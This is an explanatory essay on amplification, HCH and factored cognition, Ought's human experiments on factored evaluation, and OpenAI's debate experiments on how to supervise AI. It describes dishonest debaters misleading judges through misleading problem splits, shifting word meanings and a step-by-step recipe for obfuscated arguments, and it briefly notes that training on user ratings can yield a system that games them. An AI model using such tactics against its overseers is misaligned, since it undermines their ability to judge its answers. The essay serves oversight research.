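# How decomposed human judgments depend on the way questions are framed and split

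## Amplification and the standard of helpfulness it sets

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human ratings. A person compares two replies to the same request and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give replies of the kind she preferred. This works as long as she can tell which reply is better. She can judge a summary of a page she has just read, but she would find it much harder to judge an economic policy or a plan for securing a large computer network. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale". Developers can wait years to see how the policy turned out. Or they can train on something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, and risk producing a system that is good at getting high ratings rather than at the task itself.

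Ought, a non-profit that studied how to delegate thinking to people and machines, used the everyday example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses in its 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. One expert advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it because over ten years it saves more money and time than it takes. The person asking can't check the medicine, can't wait ten years to see the outcome before deciding, and doesn't know whether either expert is acting in her interests. The answer also depends partly on her preferences, which the experts may not know.

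Amplification is a proposal for getting a training signal in cases like this one. The person breaks the question into smaller ones, gives those to assistants, and uses their answers to judge the original question.

### The training loop

The method needs a person, H, and a model, X. Christiano and his co-authors write Amplify^H(X) for the team made up of H and several copies of X. Training goes round a loop:

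1. H receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help her answer it. A copy of X answers the smaller one. H asks another, and so on for a fixed number of turns, and then writes her answer to the original question.
2. A second model learns to predict H's moves, meaning which subquestions she asks and how she puts the subanswers together. It then stands in for her, because training needs many more examples than she could produce.
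3. X learns to give in one go the answer that the team reached in many moves.
4. The improved X takes over as the assistants, and the loop starts again.

At first X's answers are noise, so H is effectively working alone. X soon learns to copy the answers H can give unaided to easy questions. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X, and X learns those answers too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a very large team of copies of H. The tree of questions is only a way to train X, which may arrive at its answers quite differently.

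Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a network and applying a permutation many times. X learned all five nearly as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of H and split each problem in one prescribed way, and the experimenters could compute the correct answer to each problem. They write that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The experiments also didn't test what happens when two people would split a question differently.

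Amplification rests on the hypothesis of *factored cognition*, which holds that people can do a complex thinking task by splitting it into many small pieces, with each worker seeing little of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines these pieces as "mostly independent". Workers can use the split to produce an answer, which is called *factored generation*, or to judge one answer or two rival answers that someone else has produced, which is called *factored evaluation*. Ought describes factored evaluation as "effectively the same thing as amplification", provided that the verdict serves as a reward for the model. A tree of small judgments can therefore replace the human rater, and its verdict then sets the *helpfulness target*, the standard for which of an AI's possible replies counts as more helpful.

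### One question, two splits

Ought itself splits the surgery question by factors. The judge (the person who assesses a piece) can't tell whether "appearance, effectiveness" is a better list of considerations than "fraud, mutations". But she can ask which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss and which ones the latest clinical trial mentions, and anyone can check those answers by reading the posts and the trial. She then asks how surgery and glasses compare on each factor, and finally what to decide given those comparisons.

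Another careful person might skip the list of factors and ask what can happen after surgery, how likely each outcome is with this patient's eyes, and how much each would bother her. An eye surgeon would find these questions natural. The American Academy of Ophthalmology treats refractive surgery as a matter of compromises, such as whether the patient would rather do without glasses for distance or for near work, and how much she would mind haloes around lights at night.

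Suppose the patient drives a taxi at night. In the first tree, the judge at the top might see three comparisons, with appearance and ten-year cost favouring surgery and risk favouring glasses, and lean toward surgery. In the second tree, the judge sees a modest chance of lasting haloes next to a description of the patient's job, and leans toward glasses. Every worker in both trees may have answered their question sensibly.

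### HCH

Paul Christiano had defined the ideal limit of this process, called HCH for "Humans Consulting HCH", more than two years before the paper, in a post of 29 January 2016. The post is now on the forum LessWrong as paulfchristiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*. It describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could use that same machine while thinking. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end.

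He offered this as "our best way to precisely specify" what he called a person's enlightened judgment. He explains why in an earlier, longer essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*. Any complicated question depends on others. For example, how long a flight takes depends on the weather and the competence of the crew, which depends in turn on each crew member. Ideally, a person would have the right answers to all the related questions before answering the first. Let J be a function that returns an answer to every question, and let R[J] be the function that returns the answer a person gives to a question after a few days with free use of J. R[J] should be at least as good as J, because she can always repeat J's answer. If J = R[J], then more reflection of this kind changes nothing, and Christiano says that J reflects her considered judgment. Such a J is a *fixed point*, a complete set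 of answers that she would still give after consulting them. At least one fixed point exists if answers may be random, but this doesn't guarantee that there is only one.

Chess shows why someone might trust the construction. To find out whether White wins from a position, the person asks J about the position after each of White's moves, and answers yes if White wins from any of those positions. She recognises checkmates herself. As long as no chain of questions leads back to itself, every answer is correct by induction, even if she plays chess badly. For messier questions, she can ask which considerations she has overlooked, how to approach the problem, or whether a second method gives the same result.

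Christiano also gives reasons for doubt. A four-year-old with the same oracle would do no better on political economy than his first reaction, because he wouldn't know what to ask it. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that adults with a few days to spend are past that threshold, but this is a guess about people, with no support from the mathematics. Another possible fixed point is an answer that leads whoever reads it to repeat it in reply to every question. He thought this extreme case unlikely, though less unlikely where questions depend on each other in circles. In the 2016 post he adds that, in practice, the more guarded Hugh is about what he accepts from the machine, the less the system can do. He concedes there that HCH has "plenty of problems", and in a variant of the text, Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, he calls it "a pretty problematic model, but we don't yet have many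 contenders". His case for it was that it is exact and that he knew of no better model that was also exact.

Later writers distinguish two versions of HCH. In *weak HCH*, each copy receives a question, may ask subquestions, and returns an answer, with no further contact. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains that in *strong HCH* a copy can also send follow-up messages to an assistant, or pass on a reference to that assistant so that others can talk to it. This difference affects how easily a copy can recover lost information. If a subanswer puzzles her, a copy in strong HCH can ask what it meant, whereas in weak HCH she has to put a new question to a fresh copy, who knows only what that question contains.

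### A definition of the helpful reply

If amplification were a more careful way of labelling data, there would be a fact about which reply is more helpful, and the tree would measure it. If two trees disagreed, at least one would be wrong.

Christiano and colleagues write that they have no external measure of a good answer. The standard is "only implicit" in how the person combines the answers to subquestions, which usually requires both facts and value judgments. In their longest example, a person compares two designs for a city's transit system. She asks about usefulness, cost and risks, and under cost she asks how to trade expense now against expense later. That depends on interest rates, which she can look up, and on how much people care about the future, which she can't. If an external measure existed, Christiano and colleagues note, an AI could search for whatever predicted it best,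 and nobody would need the person's split. Without one, "we can use this kind of decomposition to define the task." OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), likewise describes people specifying the goal by demonstrating how to split a task, without supplying labelled data or a reward function.

So the thermometer comparison holds for only part of the surgery question. Whether this patient will get haloes is a question of fact, and if the two trees give different answers, we can eventually find out which was wrong. But the proposal has no standard outside the tree for how much haloes should count against ten years of savings. If two trees built with equal care give haloes different weights, they define two different helpful replies. A defender could argue that more reflection would bring the trees together, and may be right, but that claim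 needs its own evidence.

### Where the answer can vary

There are three places where a change that looks innocent can alter the result.

Two trees can word the same piece differently. One asks how likely haloes are to trouble the patient, and the other asks how likely her night vision is to be fine. A worker sees little besides the question, so nearly all the worker's information comes from its wording, along with any slant.

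The choice of split can affect the answer, as when a question is split by factors rather than by outcomes. Ought points out that an error by the person at the top of the tree makes the whole answer wrong, and that a bad split lower down can cause errors further up unless the people who use the result are careful.

*The combination rule* turns judgments on the pieces into a verdict on the whole. Given the same three comparisons of surgery with glasses, a judge who counts the factors picks surgery by two to one. A judge who weighs them might pick either, and one who treats any serious risk as a veto picks glasses.

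In HCH as Christiano defines it, the split, the wording of the subquestions and the way of combining answers are whatever the person would choose. *Implementing our considered judgment* holds her and her surroundings fixed, so the same few days repeat with only the question and the function J changing. This makes the definition exact, but it also makes the helpful reply depend on her *decomposition policy*, the instructions or habits that determine how she splits any question. An example in her briefing document could set that policy, and so could a past job that taught her to list factors. She can ask the machine how best to approach a question, which makes the top-level split a product of reflection, but her habits still govern how she and her copies work out the best approach.

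### What a perfect judge would do

For an ideal judge the split would make no difference, and the reason is elementary probability. Let A be the claim that the patient will be glad, ten years from now, that she had the surgery. Let B be any other claim at all. Either B is true or it isn't, so a coherent judge, meaning one whose probabilities obey the standard axioms, always has

P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not B)P(not B)

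where P(A|B) is the probability of A supposing that B is true.

Let B be "she is left with haloes at night", and suppose, with invented numbers, that a fully informed judge gives B a probability of 0.10. The judge gives A a probability of 0.30 if B is true and 0.90 if it is false. Then P(A) = 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.03 + 0.81 = 0.84. Suppose the judge instead splits on C, "she needs reading glasses within ten years", giving C 0.60, and giving A 0.80 if C is true and 0.90 if it is false. Then P(A) = 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.48 + 0.36 = 0.84 again. The results match because both splits count the same patients. Out of 1,000 patients like her, 840 are glad of the surgery. The first split sorts those 840 into 30 with haloes and 810 without, and the second sorts them into 480 who need reading glasses and 360 who don't.

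Suppose instead that the answer to one piece, the probability of A given C, comes back as 0.60 and not 0.80. The second split now gives 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, while the first still gives 0.84. If the tree recommends surgery whenever P(A) is above 0.80, the recommendation depends on the split. There are two ways this can happen:

- **Incoherence.** One person with all the facts answered all six questions, and no single set of probabilities contains her six numbers. Maybe a question about reading glasses made them loom larger than they otherwise would.
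- **Lost context.** Different people answered, and the one who gave 0.60 didn't know that the patient has said she wouldn't mind reading glasses. Had he known, he would have said 0.80. Everyone is coherent given what they know, but the sum mixes probabilities that rest on different information, and the formula doesn't allow that.

The same argument applies to value. If we replace P(A) with the average value of the outcome, a judge with settled preferences still gets the same figure from every split. But under other combination rules, such as counting factors or applying a veto, even a perfect judge can reach different verdicts from different splits. A difference between splits is therefore evidence about the judges only when we combine the pieces with the formula above or an equivalent one.

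The benchmark also assumes a judge who has already thought of everything, but amplification is meant for people who haven't. The outcome split may serve the taxi driver better only because it gets someone to ask about her job. The factor tree loses that context, but a larger one with more questions about missing information could recover it. It's less clear that extra questions would help if the judge gives haloes more weight whenever a question mentions them.

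## Ought's experiments with people, 2018 to 2020

Christiano and colleagues had used a hand-written algorithm in place of a person, so in 2018 it was still unclear whether people could answer real questions in small pieces. Ought spent a little over a year trying to find out. It used people for nearly all of this work because, as it explained in 2019, machine learning systems couldn't yet do open-ended reasoning. Some participants read a whole text while others read only a little of it. Jungwon Byun, who helped run the work, says in Latent Space's 2024 podcast *Supervise the Process of AI Research* that this was meant to simulate a future in which an AI has read far more than the person checking it.

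Nearly every question in these studies had an answer the experimenters could check, such as the right option in a reading test or what a critic thought of an album. The studies are therefore evidence of how trees of people handle questions of fact, but not of how they would judge trade-offs, such as haloes against ten years of savings.

### Reading tests and relay programming, 2018

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions on Mosaic, a web app it had built for splitting questions into trees. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, for a total of about 50 participant-hours. In all but one session they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one small piece of the work at a time and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or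 pose subquestions.

The group solved only a few of the problems it attempted. A reading question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least an hour or two when split up, but the sessions lasted an hour. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more time and practice. Overall, factored cognition seemed to Ought "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", though it added that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

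Ought changed two things as a result. It came to prefer limiting how much text each worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters, because the 90-second limit made people frantic. Failures are also easier to interpret under a text limit, since a worker with plenty of time is more likely to go wrong because of what she wasn't shown than because she rushed. The second change was to add "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit. They answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting works, and the other participants answered the more informative ones.

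The participants never settled on one way of working. They disagreed, for instance, about whether a worker should use all the time allotted to her part of the tree or return what she didn't need. A shared document listed proposed norms, but Ought reported that people didn't yet consistently endorse or follow them. Each worker brought her own decomposition policy, whereas in HCH a single person with a single policy works at every point of the tree.

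In a second project, Relay, participants worked in sequence instead of in a tree. Each person spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, and then left notes and code for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work in all, and solved four of the problems.

Ought gave good reasons not to read this result as damning for factored cognition. Some participants couldn't have solved these puzzles alone either, so a failure might have nothing to do with the ten-minute limit. Only 25 of the problems received five or more attempts. People also needed several tries to learn to make the next person's work easier instead of making as much progress as possible themselves, and strangers sometimes passed on bugs. Restating the problem in simpler terms for the next participant was one of the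 habits that seemed to help. Whoever writes the restatement has a lot of influence over what the next person thinks the problem is, but Relay didn't test how much that mattered.

### An honest expert and a malicious one, 2019

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation, for four reasons. If experts or trained models can already give good answers, there is little point in having a tree of people produce them again. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Splitting up any interesting task had turned out to need enormous trees. Finally, a model that can't copy a demonstration exactly also needs feedback on which of its imperfect attempts are better, and factored evaluation provides it.

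In the new experiments, the main question was what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. Two experts who had read the review each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. She could read at most 650 characters in total, around 110 words, so she could never read the review herself. The experts could mislead her in many ways, but they couldn't invent quotations or misstate where in the review a quotation came from.

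Each question she asked started another round of the game. Both experts answered it, and a different judge had to decide which answer was honest, with the same reading limit and the same right to ask questions. The process could end only when a judge picked an answer without asking anything.

Suppose one expert says the critic admires the album with reservations, and the other says she finds it a polite disappointment. Participants and staff came up with several ways for the judge to proceed, and Ought described four:

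- In *Claim Validation*, by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each answer into separate claims, such as "she admires it" and "she has reservations". The experts give evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better.
- In *Malicious Credences*, by Liam Donovan, the experts state how likely each answer is to be the better one and which aspects of each are likely to mislead. They then supply the evidence that should most help the judge update her beliefs.
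- In *What procedure should I use?*, by Paul Christiano and William Saunders, the judge asks the experts how she should decide and then does what they recommend.
- In *Factored Justification*, by Saunders, and Mati Roy's similar *Factored Explanation*, the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format before any judging starts. The judge then checks the two arguments.

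These four decomposition policies address the same question but would give workers quite different pieces to work on. Under Claim Validation, a worker would end up comparing quotations about the critic's reservations, while under Malicious Credences, a worker might have to decide whether a compliment in the opening paragraph was ironic. Ought gave no success rates for the policies and no comparison between them, so it is unclear how often they led to the same answer about the same review. It thought that none was sufficient on its own but that each could be developed into something better.

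Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played and got feedback, but many of the strategies players tried depended on quirks of the game or of Pitchfork reviews. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, would have to work on strategies full time. It also acknowledged that it hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even on these reviews.

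One tree grew to 42 subquestions, which 22 people worked on in 195 separate assignments, and after more than two months nobody had answered the main question. Ought called this an extreme example, but an unfinished tree can't be used to judge whether its strategy works. To fix this, Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path through the tree and each accepted the other's answers everywhere else. This lets trees finish, but the verdict then depends on which path the experts picked. Ought also began giving the same piece of work to several people and taking a vote, so that the malicious expert wouldn't win because of one person's avoidable mistake.

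### The film-review study, January 2020

For its next study, Ought's own staff devised the strategy and kept the trees small. The design resembles Factored Justification in that someone writes the whole argument in advance and judges only check it. Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

For each trial, an Ought employee read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The employee had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false. One claim was that the film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The employee then built a *claim tree*, which consists of the main claim, subclaims meant to support it, and quotations from the review meant to support each subclaim. A second employee also read the review and added rebuttals, which could contain only further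 quotations.

The judges hadn't read the review. Each saw one *step*, a single link of the tree on its own. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals and said how likely the subclaim was, from 0% to 100%. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and said how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step.

Every claim came in three versions. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1 they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2 they saw the full tree, which added subclaims between the claim and the quotations. Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, using 2,722 judgments. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps in total, a little over four each.

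Turning these judgments into a verdict takes two decisions. The first is how to combine the answers when several people judge the same step. Ought chose a percentile and a threshold, and called the step valid if that percentile of the answers was above the threshold. For example, if four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails at any threshold above that.

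The other decision is how to combine the steps. Ought used the *weakest-link rule*, which accepts a claim only if every step is valid. This suited Ought's main concern, which was to avoid accepting false claims. Someone arguing for a false claim should have to rely on a false subclaim or a bad inference somewhere, and only one judge has to catch it. But one badly chosen subclaim can also cause a true claim to be rejected, even if the other subclaims are enough to support it, and each added step is another chance for that to happen.

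### Results by depth

Without evidence, the judges' median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of 51 right. Any success at depths 1 and 2 therefore came from the arguments, not from what the judges already knew about the films.

For each depth, Ought then looked for the percentile and threshold that led to the most true claims being accepted while keeping precision above 80%. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims that are accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

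| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile of the judgments | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 claims, although the analysis is supposed to cover 49.)

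The depth-0 judges were guessing, yet the search still found settings with perfect precision, because it could pick settings that let only two claims through, both of which happened to be true. Ought chose all of these settings after seeing the data, so the figures for depths 1 and 2 are probably too favorable as well. Still, the judges do seem to have found some of the bad steps. At the 25th percentile, nine of the false claims had a step that scored below 25%, against only one of the true claims.

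Ought says its results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly. Depth 2 didn't clearly do better even though the comparison gave it an advantage. A depth-1 judge saw up to 200 characters of quotations and 200 of rebuttals, while a judge of the top step at depth 2 saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals. Some of the extra text came from a template, so the real advantage was smaller.

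### Same judgments, different verdicts

For many steps, the judges' answers were spread over much of the scale, even though they were all looking at the same few lines. They also tended to believe what they read. The average answer was above 50% for most steps, including steps whose claims the experts considered false, so averaging the judges' answers would have let more false claims through.

With judgments this scattered, a lot depends on the settings. Ought gives three examples for the depth-2 trees, all using the same judgments:

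| Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, above 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile, above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th percentile, above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

We can calculate the number of claims from these rates. With the 1st percentile, the procedure accepts 9 true claims and 1 false one. With the 25th, it accepts 12 true and 8 false. With the 50th, the median, it accepts 6 true and 4 false.

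The figure of 8 conflicts with Ought's text, which counts nine false positives at the 25th percentile and lists nine trees. But eight fits the table's precision of 0.60 and accuracy of 0.59, while nine would give 0.57 for both (12/21 and 28/49). The post doesn't explain the difference, so the safest description is "eight or nine".

Either way, moving from the 1st percentile to the 25th raises the number of accepted claims from 10 to at least 20. So the verdicts on at least ten of the 49 claims change even though people's judgments stay the same.

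In an invented example of how this happens, two steps have five judges each. The judges of step X say 20%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The judges of step Y say 35%, 40%, 80%, 85% and 90%.

| | Step X | Step Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, above 29% | about 21%: invalid | about 35%: valid |
| 25th percentile, above 50% | 55%: valid | 40%: invalid |
| 50th percentile, above 75% | 60%: invalid | 80%: valid |

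The 1st percentile is close to the lowest answer anyone gave, so using it means guessing that a lone doubter noticed something the others missed, while using the median means guessing that she made a mistake. Both guesses are reasonable. Ought could tell which worked better on these claims because it knew which claims were true. Questions of value have no list of known answers to check against, so someone would have to choose the settings on other grounds, and on this evidence the choice could change many verdicts.

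This is the clearest result in the series on whether the procedure matters, because only the settings changed. It may not carry over to better judges. The percentile would hardly have mattered if everyone had given nearly the same answer to each step, and Ought suspected that unclear instructions caused much of the disagreement. Ought suggested trying something simpler next time, such as arguments about arithmetic.

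### The "high-school activists"

Some of the false claims got through for a reason that better instructions to the judges wouldn't fix. One of them, in simplified form, was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The tree supported it with two quotations from the review:

- "activists are rich kids angry at their parents"
- "becomes a movie about slumming brats"

A judge who sees only these lines will probably think the claim is likely. "Kids" who are angry at their parents sound like teenagers, and so do "brats". But the reviewer was using these words rudely, about adults in their twenties. Anyone reading the whole review could tell from details scattered through it, such as one member of the group being a college graduate.

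Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the full text. Many of the misleading claims had

P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen to a judge who makes no mistake. She starts at 50%, like the judges who saw no evidence, so her odds are 1 to 1. She thinks a reviewer is twice as likely to write these lines about high-school students as about adults, so her odds become 2 to 1, or about 67%. If she then learned about the college graduate and the other details, and thought them 20 times as likely if the characters are adults, her odds would become 2 to 20, or about 9%. Both numbers are right given what she knows at each point, but the tree records the 67%.

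The second expert had read the review and knew the claim was false, but could answer only with quotations totalling 200 characters. Ought says a slightly longer quotation, of perhaps 300 characters, would have been enough in some such cases. In others, the relevant context was spread over a review of about 5,000 characters, and no short extract could convey it. If allowed to write a rebuttal, the expert could have explained that one of the activists had finished college. Ought proposed allowing experts to write rebuttals in their own words, supported by quotations, but hadn't tested this.

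This is the lost-context problem from the surgery example, where a worker didn't know that the patient wouldn't mind reading glasses. Adding more judges won't solve it, because a hundred careful people who see the same two quotations will agree on the wrong answer. The weakest-link rule doesn't catch it either, since it relies on a false claim having a step that looks bad, and this step looks fine given the quotations.

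Short extracts can also make a true claim look weak. One review praised a film by describing the small cruelties that a woman called Ruth puts up with until she snaps. The whole paragraph makes it clear that the critic liked the film, but no single sentence contains much about its quality, so a judge who sees only one has little reason to accept that the review is positive.

### How much depended on the split

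The judges accepted another false claim because of how its author had divided it. The claim, again simplified, was that a reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had reached audiences around the world although China had banned the film. The four subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics, stressed its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The judges accepted the inference, but it doesn't follow from these subclaims that the reviewer was excited to see the politics spread. The reviewer was in fact excited to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread.

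A different author might have made that missing link its own subclaim, "the reviewer was glad that the political message in particular was spreading". Someone would then have had to find a quotation in the review to support it, and there was none. A different split would therefore probably have exposed the flaw, though nobody built that tree.

The true claims that the procedure rejected offer similar hints. Ought reviewed 12 of them and concluded that mistakes by the people who built the trees had contributed substantially to 8 of the rejections. In three of them, the author had used subclaims that were more specific than necessary. Under the weakest-link rule, an unnecessary detail that the quotations don't support is enough to reject a true claim, so a more cautious author could have got the same claim accepted.

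This is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the split. Each claim had one author, who built one tree for it, so there is no second tree to compare. The closest comparison is between depth 1 and depth 2, which present the same claim in two ways. But Ought found no clear difference in performance between them, and in its main comparison the percentile and threshold changed along with the depth. The totals also don't show whether the same claims passed at both depths. Nine true claims passed at depth 1 and ten at depth 2, out of about 25, so the two groups might not overlap at all. Ought released the full dataset, so anyone could count the overlap.

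A proper test would have two people independently build trees for each claim, with the settings fixed in advance. It would also need two panels to judge the *same* tree, because these judges disagreed so much that two panels would sometimes reach different verdicts on identical material. Only disagreement beyond that level would be evidence that the split affected the verdict.

Other features of the study limit how far its results apply to claims in general. The people who chose the claims knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions to pick ones that a depth-2 tree could support well. The judges' instructions changed slightly during the study. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, which could give them context they weren't supposed to have, although Ought tried to avoid this and threw out judgments from people who said it had happened. Ought also doubted some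 of its own answers. It thought the claims in three of the nine trees it listed as false positives weren't necessarily false, and it called the truth of five of the 12 rejected true claims ambiguous. Some apparent errors by the judges may have been errors by the experts who had read the whole review.

### Why the series ended

The January 2020 post suggests that larger trees might one day evaluate claims about entire collections of books. In October 2020, Ought wrote that it had already wrapped up factored evaluation at the end of 2019 and had since built Elicit, a forecasting tool. Owain Evans had announced the study on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Wei Dai, a regular writer on the forum, later asked there whether this was the final update. The results didn't seem very conclusive to him, and he wanted to know what had happened and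 what it implied for proposals that rely on factored cognition.

Ought's later statements answer this only in part. *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) calls factored cognition and factored evaluation "yet unproven" and says that human work is too expensive for Ought's goal of making good reasoning available at very large scale. In the 2024 Latent Space podcast, Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, said that if suitable models had existed in 2017, Ought could have run the same experiments with models. Byun added that both of them were product people at heart and that a product seemed a more direct way to have an effect than publishing research for others to use. These explanations point to cost and a change of direction. Neither founder claimed there that the experiments had shown factored cognition to work or to fail.

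Elicit soon changed too. Byun told Latent Space that people trying to make good forecasts had been held back more by the research behind them than by the probabilities, and that this and the arrival of the language model GPT-3 led the team to build a research assistant. In August 2022 Ought described Elicit's design as "an implementation of factored cognition", with language models now doing the small pieces of work. Asked that month whether anyone elsewhere was still researching the idea, Ought named people at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in it. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. In June 2026 Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Radically Better Reasoning* that he still regards it as an open question how far to check an AI's process and how far to check its output.

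## Debate experiments in which an opponent chooses the split

In the second half of 2019, while Ought was finishing its film-review study, a team at OpenAI ran experiments in which one participant wanted the judge to accept a wrong answer and could split the question in whatever way helped. In Ought's game, the malicious expert had the same aim, but the judge chose the questions.

The OpenAI team was testing *debate*, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It trains two AI systems to argue against each other in short statements, after which a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Beth Barnes, one of the experimenters, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to amplification. Both rely on a tree of small questions, but a debate follows only one path through the tree, and the hope is that the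 honest debater will steer it to the opponent's mistake. Irving and his co-authors supported this hope by proving that, if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time.

### Physics puzzles

Most of the debates in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) were about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the physics argued for different answers, one honestly and one dishonestly. The judge, who didn't understand the physics, had ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The team wanted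 judges to be right more than 90% of the time, because a small edge for honesty wouldn't show that the method worked.

Early debates in free text were unreliable, even when the team brought in very capable judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. Often the dishonest debater misled judges by "breaking down the problem in the wrong way" and then making claims that were each true but led, within that framework, to the wrong answer. The honest debater seemed to do worse when she could only attack her opponent's framework than when she also presented her own. The team reported this as an impression, without success rates. But these debates go beyond anything in Ought's data, because the split could mislead judges even when every piece survived inspection.

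The team responded by adding structure to the debates. Both debaters now simultaneously wrote a case of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, and each objected to the other's case. The debate then moved to one disputed objection, and from there to a smaller one, until the judge had a single narrow point to decide.

### Words with two meanings

Narrowing a dispute helps only if the words keep their meaning as the claims get smaller. Barnes and colleagues give a toy case in which the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When pressed, he claims that there are five primes up to 10, and then that there are two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, 5 and 7, but his split counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the split is sound but the claim is false. As long as he doesn't say which he means, he can answer either objection.

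The same thing happened in a real debate about an iceberg with air inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but the displacement of the whole object, including the air, doesn't. The dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice when the honest debater challenged the claim about displacement, and the whole object when she challenged the claim about spilling. The honest debater could explain the switch, but this was hard to do within the character limit and didn't reliably persuade judges.

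The team's answer was *cross-examination*. A debater may question a copy of her opponent saved at the moment he made a statement, so the copy doesn't know which part of the argument she attacked later. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means the ice, she attacks the step from displacement to spilling, and if it says the whole object, she attacks the claim that displacement rises. If different copies give different answers, she shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the experimenters either replayed the debate from an earlier point after a surprising answer or proposed using a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. Barnes and colleagues found the rule promising in several examples.

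By December 2020 the team had added more rules, which Barnes and Christiano list in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020):

- Each round includes the question of which main answer is better given the subanswers so far. This gives the honest debater somewhere to object when the claims are all correct but their overall implication is misleading.
- Debaters argue about which answer is better, because whether a sentence is "true" is often unclear.
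- A debater who wants to follow a branch pays a small part of his score, which stops him from asking the same thing forever.
- Debaters state probabilities and earn points for accuracy. If the honest figure is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, simply picking the better answer would favour him 98% of the time.

### A flaw that nobody can find

None of these rules dealt with a problem that had already come up in 2019. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that both squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She knew this argument had to be wrong, but couldn't find the mistake when she played the honest debater.

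Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*, and they describe a recipe for making one. In formal logic it goes as follows:

1. The dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. He picks a claim A that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle.
2. He asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the conditional fails, and if A is false, the first assertion fails. (Logicians count a conditional as true when its first part is false.)
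3. He splits each assertion again in the same way. To defend A, he picks another undecided claim B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if that conditional holds, then A".
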